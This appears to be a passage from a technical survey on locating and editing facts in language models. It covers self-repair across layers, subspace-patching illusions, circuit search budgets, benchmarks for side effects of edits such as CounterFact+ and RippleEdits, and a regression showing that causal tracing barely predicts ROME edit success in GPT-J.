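A model's later layers also react to the intervention itself. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family model, using 1,209 CounterFact prompts. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer while all other outputs stay fixed. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let the later layers recompute. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

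The later layers were making up for part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. After McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than in the intact model. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two reactions together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, they explained 92 per cent of the variance in how later layers' contributions changed. Researchers in an earlier study had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without dropout.

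Self-repair can make a concentrated effect look spread out. Suppose layer A directly contributes 10 logits to an answer and layers B and C contribute 2 each, so that A has 71 per cent of the total. If later layers make up 70 per cent of the loss when A is removed, but none of the loss when B or C is, removing the layers one at a time gives scores of 3, 2 and 2, and A's share drops to 43 per cent. With full repair, A would score zero. McGrath and colleagues warn against treating a component as unimportant because its removal has little effect, and they expect important components to be more robust. The 70 per cent figure comes from removing outputs, so it doesn't carry over directly to causal tracing, which restores them.

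Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related reaction in unaltered models. They compared what neighbouring layers add to the running vector, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and -1 for opposite ones. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the average for neighbouring layers was about -0.2, so each layer partly undid what the one before it had added. The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, and was absent in GPT-2 and Phi.

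To check that a layer was reacting to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues rescaled the earlier layer's contribution. When they doubled it, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often added something in the same direction as the missing contribution, especially early in the model, though they caution that this may come from a separate repair mechanism. The next layer also treated the strongest directions in the earlier layer's output differently, cancelling some almost completely and reinforcing others by about half.

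In these newer models, a layer's score therefore measures the effect that remains after the next layer's correction. The best-known tracing results come from GPT-2 XL, whose model family doesn't show this pattern, so its traces may not be typical. Later layers may also cancel part of an edit, because an edited layer passes on an unfamiliar output, but neither study edited any weights.

### Directions inside a layer

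Some researchers try to locate effects more precisely than a whole layer by patching a single direction in the layer's activations. They change the activation's component along that direction and leave the rest alone. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can produce the right output through a path the model doesn't normally use.

They illustrate this with a toy network that copies its input $x$. It has three hidden units with values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$. Only the third unit transmits the input. The first varies with the input but has no influence on the output, and the second could influence the output but is always 0. Now take the input 1, with hidden values $(1, 0, 1)$, and patch it from the input 5, with hidden values $(5, 0, 5)$, along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$:

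$$(1,0,1) + \frac{5-1}{\sqrt{2}}\, v = (3, 2, 1)$$

The output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, as it would be if the input were 5. The patch produces this result by using the variation in the first unit to activate the second. It leaves the third unit unchanged, even though it appears to have found where the network holds its input.

In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction in MLP layer 8 that would encode the order of the two names in the John and Mary task. Patching the direction they found reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 per cent, but patching the whole layer, which contains that direction, did not reduce it at all. The conference version, also titled *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), adds that the effect is strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

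Makelov and colleagues call this an illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The test for an illusion is to delete the part of a direction that cannot affect the output and see whether the patch still works. Wu and colleagues applied it to the third unit of the toy network, which does transmit the input. Patching that unit gives 5, but only 1.8 after the deletion, so the test would class the correct unit as an illusion too. They also find the GPT-2 evidence weak, because patches in the MLP layer made the model switch names in at most 4.2 per cent of cases. In their view, such patches reveal real facts about how a network represents information. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper.

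The reply weakens the test more than it weakens the warning, because the toy patch still succeeds without using the unit that carries the signal, whatever one calls that. This problem doesn't directly affect ordinary causal tracing, which restores whole outputs, but it does affect rank-one edits. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction in an MLP layer is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit of the layer's second matrix. The input to that matrix differs from subject to subject, partly in ways the matrix ignores. An edit can attach a new output to one of those ignored differences, creating a previously inactive path. They suggest this explains why Hase and colleagues found that ROME also works in layers where the fact does not appear to be stored. The explanation shows how such an edit could work, but not that every successful edit works this way.

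### Search budgets and random controls

Searches for a small set of responsible components, often called a circuit, add another setting: how many candidates to keep. Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, tested its influence. They asked whether a few components produce the habit of code models of writing Python when the prompt leaves the language open. They used five base models and their five instruction-tuned versions, with Rust, C# and PHP as the alternatives to Python. Each search went as follows:

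1. Replace the output of each attention head and MLP block with its average, and rank the components by how much the preference for the alternative language drops.
2. Keep the top 12 components, or the top 40.
3. Patch the kept components from a run in the other language into a Python run, and look for a smaller set that achieves 90 per cent of their joint effect.
4. Compare that set with 30 random sets of the same size, and correct for the number of tests.

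Patching any set of components may have some effect, and the random sets show how much to expect from size alone. In the base models, the circuit had a larger effect than the random sets and moved the preference towards the intended language in one of 15 settings with a budget of 12, and in six with a budget of 40. The table shows how far the circuit moved the preference score, which runs from -1 (Python) to 1 (the other language).

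| Model and language | Shift, budget 12 | Shift, budget 40 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B, Rust | +0.07 (beats random) | +0.07 (beats random) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, C# | -0.02 | +0.61 (beats random) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, PHP | -0.01 | +1.25 (beats random) |
| CodeLlama-7B, C# | -0.41 (wrong direction) | -0.43 (wrong direction) |

The larger circuit in the Qwen model had only four components. That would have fit within the smaller budget, but the search with that budget returned a set with no useful effect. The circuit for C# in DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B included 39 of the 40 candidates, so a circuit can beat random sets without its effect being concentrated in a few components. The results in the wrong direction for C# in CodeLlama-7B were also statistically significant. All five such results came from searches that failed to find a smaller set and returned every candidate, including late components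 whose transplanted activations disrupt the model.

The choice of prompts mattered even more. Kumar and colleagues measured the preference as the gap in score between a prompt in the other language and one in Python. The gap was about 1.6 on short prompts that end with a language tag, but only about 0.01 on real programs, because the models were not about to write a language-specific keyword at the point of measurement. On real programs, the effect did not look localised under any setting, because there was almost no preference for the patches to change.

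### Checks before a forecast

To predict which edits will stay narrow, a measure has to rank facts from most to least concentrated, and that ranking has to survive reasonable changes of method. The experiments above suggest these checks:

1. Trace each fact with swapped words and logit differences, as Zhang and Nanda recommend, and again with noise and probabilities. Most facts should keep their place in the ranking.
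2. Report scores for single layers next to those for windows, and set aside peaks from windows that run past either end of the model.
3. Compare direct with total effects, to see how much later layers compensate.
4. If the result is one direction inside a layer, patch the whole layer as well, and use prompts that played no part in the search.
5. Repeat any search with several budgets, as Kumar and colleagues advise, and report the size of the set it returns each time.
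6. Compare the located components with random sets of the same size, correct for the number of tests, and check that the effect points the right way.
7. Fix the settings before looking at how the edits turned out. Two kinds of corruption, two scores, three window sizes and two budgets already make 24 combinations. Even if none of them had any predictive value, about one would be expected to pass the usual 5 per cent significance test by chance.

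## Measuring what else an edit changes

After an edit changes a model's location for the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model may also place the Louvre in Rome, get the tower's opening date wrong, mention Rome in unrelated text or write less coherently. Researchers test for these side effects separately, and an edit that looks narrow on one test can do badly on another.

### Similar subjects

For the tower edit, CounterFact's neighbourhood score checks whether "Paris" stays more probable than "Rome" for other sights in Paris, such as the Louvre. Hase and colleagues use a graded version, which measures how far the probability of "Rome" has moved:

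$$1 - \frac{|p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}|}{0.5 + |p_{\text{before}} - 0.5|}$$

Here $p_{\text{before}}$ and $p_{\text{after}}$ are the probabilities that the unedited and edited models give "Rome" on the prompt about the Louvre. The denominator is the largest possible change from $p_{\text{before}}$. If "Rome" starts at 0.02, its probability can rise by at most 0.98, which equals the denominator, 0.5 + 0.48. A score of 1 means no change and 0 means the largest possible change. Hase and colleagues measure success with a similarly scaled rewrite score, which divides the new object's gain in probability on the edited prompt by the largest possible gain.

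The table gives invented probabilities for "The Louvre is in the city of", before the edit and in three models after it.

| | Paris | Rome | London | Other | CounterFact test | Normalised score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.30 | | | |
| Small shift to Rome | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.30 | pass | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Large shift to Rome | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.30 | fail | 0.49 | 1.01 |
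| Large shift to London | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.30 | pass | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The model in the last row now places the Louvre in London, but it does perfectly on both neighbourhood tests because "Rome" has gained nothing. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in the last column does detect the change. It compares the probabilities of all possible next words $w$ before and after the edit:

$$\sum_w p_{\text{before}}(w)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{before}}(w)}{p_{\text{after}}(w)}$$

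Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues added this measure to CounterFact in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023). They had noticed that an edit moving the Louvre to Rome also raised the scores of related words such as "Vatican", which comparing only "Paris" with "Rome" would miss.

The KL divergence needs only the unedited model for comparison, so researchers can compute it on prompts that have no agreed right answer. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) recommends such comparisons and adds a measure that is easier to interpret, the overlap between the most probable words before and after the edit. If four of the top five words stay the same, the overlap is 0.8. Other researchers record changes in logits, and some try to predict these changes before editing.

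None of these measures separates harmful changes from harmless ones. On prompts within the edit's scope, part of the change is intended. *KLOD* (2026) accounts for the intended part by computing a separate KL divergence over all words except the new answer. If "Rome" rises to 0.90 on the edited prompt, the other words must lose probability, but their relative proportions can stay the same.

### Prompts that mention the edited subject

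CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts name subjects similar to the edited one, but not the edited subject itself. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found that this leaves out the prompts where the damage is worst. After they edited a mid-sized GPT-2 model to place the Louvre in Rome, mentioning the Louvre was enough to make it complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They call such edits "loud facts".

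CounterFact+ measures the problem by putting a statement of the edit in front of each neighbourhood prompt. For example, one edit makes English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The original test prompt is "The native language of Montesquieu is", and CounterFact+ adds a sentence before it that gives Darrieux's mother tongue as English. The right answer for Montesquieu is still French. The table shows the neighbourhood scores.

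| | GPT-2 XL, original | GPT-2 XL, edit in front | GPT-J, original | GPT-J, edit in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| ROME | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

Even the unedited models do worse with the extra sentence, probably because language models tend to repeat recent words. In GPT-J, the unedited model's score drops by 20 points, and the score of the model edited with ROME drops by 46. The KL divergence is a cleaner measure because it compares the edited and unedited models on the same prompt. For ROME in GPT-2 XL, it was 22 times as high with the extra sentence as without it, compared with 1.3 times for constrained fine-tuning.

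The extra sentence also reverses the ranking of the editors. MEMIT scores highest in both models on the original prompts, but constrained fine-tuning does best when the edit is stated before the prompt. Part of its advantage may come from making a weaker edit, since Meng and colleagues found that it carried the new fact over to only about half as many paraphrases as ROME did.

Even in prompts where the new fact should apply, whether the model uses it also depends on whether the subject is named. In informal tests on early GPT models, a model with the Darrieux edit answered "English" when the prompt named her, but "French" when it identified her only by one of her films. After the tower edit, a prompt about Rome that didn't name the tower produced text about the Colosseum. An edit that changed where cheese comes from had no effect on predictions for the French word "fromage", but it did change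 those for cheddar, which the edit had not named. This is expected because ROME ties the new fact to the subject's key and also affects similar keys. Leaving the subject's name out of the prompts therefore makes it easier for an edit to pass a test of side effects and harder to pass a test of whether the model has learned the new fact.

### Consequences and facts that should stay

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests how an edit affects closely connected facts. They use "ripple effects" to mean the further changes that an edit logically requires. Four of their six criteria test for these changes, and the other two test whether other facts stay the same. The table applies the criteria to the tower edit where possible.

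| Criterion | Example | Right answer after the edit | Should it change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | The country the Eiffel Tower is in | Italy | Yes |
| Compositionality I (facts about the new object) | The river through the Eiffel Tower's city | Tiber | Yes |
| Compositionality II (another subject linked to the edited one) | The city of Gustave Eiffel's best-known tower | Rome | Yes |
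| Subject aliasing | The city of "La Tour Eiffel" | Rome | Yes |
| Preservation | Prince's sister Tyka Nelson, after an edit gives him another sibling | Still his sister | No |
| Relation specificity | The year the Eiffel Tower opened | 1889 | No |

Preservation applies only to relations that can have several objects, so the example uses siblings. An editor that did nothing would score perfectly on the last two criteria and fail the first four, so an average over all six mixes incomplete edits with side effects.

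Cohen and colleagues generated the tests from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They counted only edits that had worked and only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. In GPT-2 XL, relation specificity averaged 37.6 per cent after a ROME edit, and the other two editors they tried, MEND and MEMIT, did about as badly. The model therefore got most of the tested facts about the edited subject wrong, even though it had known them before and the edit should not have affected them. ROME's neighbourhood score in the same model had dropped by less than three points, so an edit can damage facts about its own subject far more than facts about similar subjects.

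The required changes often failed too. ROME passed 53.8 per cent of the logical generalisation tests in GPT-J when the edited facts were random, but only 5.5 per cent when they were about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues read 200 failures in GPT-2 after ROME edits. The model still gave its old answer in 27 per cent of them, and in the rest it gave a new wrong answer, produced unrelated text or avoided the question. Writing the new fact into the prompt, without changing the weights, gave better results than ROME in the two models where the team compared the methods.

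Newer models have the same problem. Park and Jo used MEMIT to make 100 edits to popular facts and scored only the edits that passed the benchmark's check. This left 44 per cent of the edits in Llama 3 and 99 per cent in Qwen2.5.

| | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that passed the check | 44% | 99% |
| Logical generalisation | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Compositionality I | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Subject aliasing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
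| Preservation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Relation specificity | 0.65 | 0.41 |

The two columns cover different sets of edits, so they don't show that Llama 3 is safer to edit. Its edits may have passed the check mainly on easier facts. But both models failed many questions about unrelated properties of the edited subject.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "ripple effect" more broadly, for damage as well as required changes, but scores the two separately. On average across five editors on GPT-J, 62.5 per cent of the facts that should have changed did so, and 64.7 per cent of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. A single score would hide the trade-off between ROME and AlphaEdit, an editor designed to protect existing knowledge. AlphaEdit made more of the required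 changes than ROME (66.8 per cent against 60.5) but also made more of the other facts wrong (71.2 against 65.9).

RippleEdits tests only facts within two steps of the edited fact. Cohen and colleagues point out that it does not check, for example, whether editing the capital of France changes the model's answer about the population of Poland. They add that it is hard to decide automatically which distant facts an edit should affect.

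### Letting the model write its own answer

Many editing studies score answers by teacher forcing. Suppose an edit should make the model answer "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", where each name is one token. The tester checks whether the model predicts "Wilhelm", then supplies "Wilhelm" and checks for "Conrad", then supplies "Wilhelm Conrad" and checks for "Röntgen". A model that starts with "Albert" can still get the other two tokens right and score 67 per cent, even though it would give the wrong name in normal use.

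In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much such choices matter. They collected 19,249 questions from ordinary question-answering datasets and edited models to correct answers the models had got wrong. Published success rates for editors were about 96 per cent, but with realistic scoring the average on Llama 2 was 38.5 per cent. They then varied the scoring on 3,000 of the questions with Llama 3 8B. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it and adds one more. WISE is an editor that stores new facts in an added memory module.

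| Scoring | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question, correct prefix supplied | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% |
| Task instruction before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% |
| Model continues from its own words | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% |
| Another model judges the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% |
| Answer runs until the model stops | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% |

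ROME's largest loss is in the last row. The usual tests cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, so they miss anything the model generates after that. Edited models often repeated the answer many times or added something false. For example, when the target was "April 1st", one model generated "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

Teacher forcing can make a weak edit look like a narrow one by scoring its success near 100 per cent. GRACE, which keeps its edits in a separate module, is an extreme case of a weak edit with few side effects. After 1,000 edits, the model's answers to all the unrelated questions tested were unchanged, but it answered only about 2 per cent of the edited questions correctly.

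The measured damage also depends on the scoring method. After 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with WISE, 74.3 per cent of unrelated answers appeared to survive under the usual scoring, compared with 10.4 per cent when the model wrote its own answers.

### General abilities and repeated edits

Single edits did little damage to the models' answers to the unrelated questions that Yang and colleagues used, such as when London's clock tower was built. Large losses appeared when they made successive edits without restoring the original weights. After 1,000 edits with either ROME or MEMIT, each of three models answered at most 0.2 per cent of the edited questions correctly. In a smaller test that used MEMIT to write 100 facts in five batches of 20, success on the first batch fell sharply as later batches were added.

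*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) distinguishes this forgetting of earlier edits from the loss of general abilities, which researchers call model collapse when it is severe. Researchers test for this loss by giving the edited model standard language tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of film reviews, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, or answering exam questions. *ManiEdit* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B after edits that inserted free text. With two earlier editing methods, AnyEdit and RECT, accuracy on three such tasks fell to nearly zero within 100 edits. Each task has only two possible answers, so guessing would have scored far higher, and the models had probably stopped giving usable answers. With the paper's new method, accuracy stayed within two points of the unedited model's after 500 edits.

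Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, link the collapse of repeatedly edited models to the directions in which a weight matrix amplifies its input most. Repeated edits gradually disrupt these directions, and the disruption correlates closely with the loss of general abilities and editing success. In tests of up to 20,000 edits, protecting these directions preserved much of the model's ability.

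The number of edits alone doesn't determine the damage. Park and Jo wrote up to 2,000 facts at once into two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream. The models' average accuracy on six general tasks hardly changed (from 76.3 to 76.8 per cent in LLaDA). But after single edits to the same models, relation specificity was only 0.65 in LLaDA and 0.56 in Dream. These two figures are rough because only about 20 edits per model passed the check, but they suggest that a model can keep its general abilities while losing facts about the edited subjects.

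Researchers need to test a model at several points in a series of edits to find out when damage begins. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how to stop models reciting training text, applies 100 edits in three orders and tests after 1, 10, 25, 50 and 100 edits. It also checks whether the model can still produce the targeted words in other contexts where they belong. For the tower edit, this would mean checking that the model still names Paris as the capital of France.

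### Searching for changes nobody expected

All the tests so far require someone to decide in advance what might go wrong. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, have language models search for differences instead:

1. Group a large set of prompts by topic, and let the original and the edited model answer each prompt in free text.
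2. For each group, show a language model about 20 pairs of answers and have it describe how the two models differ.
3. Give this description to another language model, together with new answers from the same group, and have it score which model each answer resembles. It does not know which model wrote them.
4. Keep the description if the scores separate the two models better than chance, after a correction for the number of descriptions tested.

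To check the method, Pope and colleagues gave a model hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personalities. The method identified the personality in every run, even though they left out the prompts written for that personality.

They then made ten ROME edits in a row to Llama 3 8B. About 37 of the 50 descriptions based on prompts about people and social groups passed the test, as did 41 of the 135 based on prompts about personality and values. The edited model often brought up Belarus, Albania or the USSR, and described entertainers as political figures. One edit's target was Tirana, the Albanian capital. The edited model was also more likely to justify harm or deception. A conventional test of the same traits, which compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no", had shown almost no change.

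The procedure confirmed no differences on the personality prompts for a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, so it doesn't report differences everywhere. It did find that this model gave vaguer and less accurate answers about people and groups, so the choice of prompts affects what it can detect. Pope and colleagues warn that it can miss rare failures, and that a description that passes may still be wrong in some details. Their editing result shows that small factual edits can come with broad changes in behaviour. Because it comes from one set of ten edits, without a comparison set made elsewhere in the model, it doesn't show how much of the change a single edit causes or whether the choice of layer matters.

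### Evidence needed to call an edit narrow

For a single factual edit, a study should at least test other properties of the edited subject, facts about similar subjects, and unrelated prompts both with and without the subject's name in front. RippleEdits and CounterFact+ both showed large losses after edits that had barely lowered the original neighbourhood score, so that score can't replace the other tests. The study should also have the model write freely, compare its word probabilities with those of the unedited model, and test its general ability. If an edit moves a tower to Rome but the model still says it is in France, that counts against the edit's success, not its narrowness. To support a claim about repeated editing, a study should run the same tests on a model that contains all the edits.

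Testing whether concentration predicts side effects also requires a measure of damage that varies from fact to fact. MEMIT lowered GPT-J's original neighbourhood score only from 0.83 to 0.82, which leaves little damage for concentration to predict. A study that used only this score might find no relation between concentration and side effects just because its test detected so few side effects.

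## The GPT-J regression: tracing effects against edit outcomes on 652 facts

In the 2022 studies, tracing effects and editing scores peaked in roughly the same layers on average. Hase and colleagues checked whether the two also correspond for individual facts. If GPT-J retrieves one fact mainly through layer 5 and another mainly through layer 17, an edit at layer 5 should work better on the first fact than on the second.

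### One trace and several edits per fact

The researchers took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the facts that GPT-J already knew, meaning that the true object appeared within the first 36 tokens of its continuation. It passed on 32.6 per cent of the prompts, which left 652 facts. They put each fact through two procedures:

1. To trace it, they used causal tracing with a window of five MLP layers. This gives a value for every token at every layer, and they kept the highest value at each layer.
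2. To edit it, they used ROME to write CounterFact's false object into layer 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 or 28 (the last layer). They measured success with the rewrite score, where 1 is the best possible result.

For many facts, the tracing effect was largest outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit in GPT-J (counting from 1). The effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 for some of these facts and in layers 16 to 20 for others, yet edits at layer 6 changed nearly all of them.

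### How to read R-squared

A regression is a formula that predicts one quantity from others. R-squared measures how good its predictions are:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the actual score of edit $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is its predicted score and $\bar{y}$ is the average actual score. A value of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and a value of 0 means they are no better than predicting the average every time.

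As an invented example, suppose two facts score 0.98 and 1.00 after edits at layer 6, and 0.50 and 0.52 after edits at layer 28. The overall average is 0.75, and the squared distances from it add up to 0.2308. A formula that uses only the layer predicts 0.99 for layer 6 and 0.51 for layer 28. Each prediction is off by 0.01, so the squared errors add up to 0.0004 and R-squared is 0.998.

Hase and colleagues fitted three such formulas. The first used only the layer, and so predicted each layer's average score. The second used only the tracing effect at the edited layer. The third used both and could fit a different line at each layer. The third formula's improvement over the first shows how much tracing adds once the edited layer is known.

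In the invented example, that gain could be at most 0.002, even if tracing perfectly predicted which of the two facts scores higher. So a small gain can mean either that tracing is uninformative or that the layer already explains almost all the variation.

### Tracing hardly predicts success

For ROME edits, the three formulas gave these results:

| Predictor | R-squared | Average error in the predicted rewrite score |
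|---|---|---|
| Edited layer | 0.947 | 0.02 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 | 0.21 |
| Both | 0.948 | not reported |

The tracing effect added 0.001 to the R-squared. With more than 5,000 edits, even an increase this small is statistically significant, but it is useless for choosing a layer. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was -0.13, so facts with a stronger effect there were slightly harder to edit. Squaring the correlation shows that the tracing effect explained less than 2 per cent of the variance in rewrite score at that layer. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

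The figure of 0.947 is less impressive than it looks because it mostly reflects ROME's failure in the last layer, layer 28. ROME's average rewrite score was 0.99 at layer 6 and above 0.96 at every tested layer except layer 28. The reported prediction errors imply a standard deviation of about 0.32 across all edits. Since the averages at the other layers were so close together, the average at layer 28 must have been near zero. This is probably because ROME changes what an MLP block writes at the last token of the subject, and only attention in a later layer can carry that change to the end of the prompt, but no layer follows layer 28.

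Edit success varied little among the layers where ROME works, so there was little variation for any measure to predict. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and tracing effects explained roughly a fiftieth of the remaining 5.3 per cent.

The ceiling can't be the whole explanation, because tracing effects also poorly predicted outcomes with more room to vary. For the paraphrase score, the layer alone gave an R-squared of 0.279, and adding the tracing effect raised it only to 0.303. R-squared doesn't show the direction of a relationship, so even this small gain need not mean that higher tracing effects go with better edits. When the researchers averaged the rewrite, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, the average had a somewhat negative relationship with the tracing effect at most layers.

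They also tried restoring ten layers at a time, using only the effect at the last subject token, and replacing tracing with a test that sets clean MLP outputs at the subject to zero. None of these variations produced a useful predictor, and neither did repeating the analysis on GPT-2 XL with edits at 14 layers. On questions from the zsRE dataset, R-squared was 0.795 for the edit layer and 0.042 for the tracing effect.

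### Five things an edit can do to a fact

Perhaps causal tracing results don't match ROME's edit outcomes because tracing measures the recovery of an old fact, while ROME writes a new one. To test this, Hase and colleagues defined four more editing problems, each closer to tracing in some respect. Their example is the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", which GPT-J completes with "Spain".

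- Error Injection is the usual problem: make the model answer "Sweden".
- Tracing Reversal makes the model give the answer it produces when the subject is noisy.
- Fact Erasure lowers the probability of "Spain".
- Fact Amplification raises the probability of "Spain".
- Fact Forcing also raises the probability of "Spain", but on a prompt whose subject is noisy, as in causal tracing.

They used four editors on each problem: ROME, MEMIT spread over five layers, and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The five-layer editors could change exactly the layers that tracing had restored. The table shows how much adding the tracing effect raised R-squared for the rewrite score when the regression already included the layer.

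| Problem | Fine-tuning, 1 layer | Fine-tuning, 5 layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Tracing Reversal | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.006 |
| Fact Erasure | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fact Amplification | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Fact Forcing | 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.003 | 0.009 |

The Fact Erasure row counts most against the intuition behind localisation. Knowing where a fact sits didn't improve erasure with any of the four editors, though it ought to help with removing a fact even if a new one could go anywhere.

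Fact Forcing with fine-tuning is the one case with a visible positive relation. Tracing added about 3 points of R-squared, or roughly 9 per cent of the variance that the layer had left unexplained. The researchers attributed the relation to the noisy subject after ruling out two other causes. The choice of target can't be responsible, because injecting "Sweden", restoring the noisy answer and amplifying "Spain" gave similar results. Nor does it matter whether the edit raises or lowers a probability, because erasure and amplification also gave similar results.

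If they are right, a tracing effect gives some information about how to repair a run disrupted by noise, which few people need to do, and very little about how to change the answer to a normal prompt. Even for Fact Forcing, choosing an early-to-middle layer for every fact worked better than choosing each fact's layer from its own trace.

### Side effects on similar subjects

An appendix repeats the whole analysis with the graded neighbourhood score as the outcome. Here are the R-squared values for the usual problem and for the two largest exceptions:

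| Problem and editor | Layer | Tracing effect | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection, fine-tuning, 1 layer | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Error Injection, fine-tuning, 5 layers | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| Error Injection, ROME | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| Error Injection, MEMIT | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Fact Forcing, ROME | 0.299 | 0.022 | 0.311 |
| Fact Forcing, MEMIT | 0.046 | 0.012 | 0.066 |

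Across all 20 combinations of problem and editor, the tracing effect added at most 0.02 to R². The layer also explained little, at most 5.4 per cent of the variance, except for ROME with Fact Forcing.

These results are relevant to the confinement question because ROME changes the same number of weights at every layer. The tracing effect explained 0.3 per cent of the variation in damage to neighbours. The GPT-J results therefore provide almost no evidence, at the level of whole layers, that editing the located place is safer.

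The null result for side effects differs from the one for edit success, where the layer had already explained nearly all of the variance. Here, almost all of the variance is between edits to different facts at the same layer, so there was plenty left for a good predictor to explain. Editing some facts evidently harmed neighbouring facts more than editing others did, and the tracing effect didn't identify which.

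R-squared is a ratio, however, and doesn't show how large those differences were. They may have been small, because these prompts miss much of the damage that ROME does. The rows for the other four problems are also less informative than those for Error Injection, because the researchers used the same neighbourhood score for all five. After an edit that amplifies "Spain", the score still measures the probability of "Sweden".

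### Side effects on the subject itself

Hase and colleagues also built an automatic measure of essence drift, the change in the edited subject's basic character that Meng and colleagues had noticed. Before editing, they had the model continue "[subject] is a" five times, which tends to produce a description of the subject's main properties. After the edit, they measured the model's perplexity on these five texts, which rises as the model assigns them lower probability. The essence score is 1 if perplexity doesn't rise and 0 if it rises by 5 or more.

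Edits in later layers generally had better essence scores, roughly the opposite of the pattern for the other measures. Including the essence score in the overall average shrank the differences between layers and moved the best layers slightly towards the middle of the model. The safest layer therefore depends on which side effect one measures, since a layer that works well for the new fact and its paraphrases can be a poor choice for preserving everything else about the subject.

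The paper acknowledges that the measure is a rough proxy. A description written before the edit may mention the property that the edit changes, in which case some of the rise in perplexity is intended. A failed edit also leaves the old description intact, so the last layer should score well because edits there tend to fail. The paper reports essence scores by layer but no regression of those scores on tracing effects, so it is still unclear whether tracing predicts this kind of damage.

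### The 74 facts with concentrated effects

One objection to the main result is that most facts may be spread so widely that an edit at any layer reaches part of them. Tracing could then still be useful for the facts stored in one place. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on the 74 facts they classed as concentrated, meaning that at most three other layers had at least half the tracing effect of the strongest layer.

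| Facts | Layer | Tracing effect | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 652 | 0.947 | 0.016 | 0.948 |
| 74 with concentrated effects | 0.927 | 0.020 | 0.929 |

The result barely changed, and the largest gain from tracing across all problems and editors was again 0.032, for Fact Forcing with fine-tuning. So even when a fact appeared to depend on a few layers, editing those layers was no more successful than editing others.

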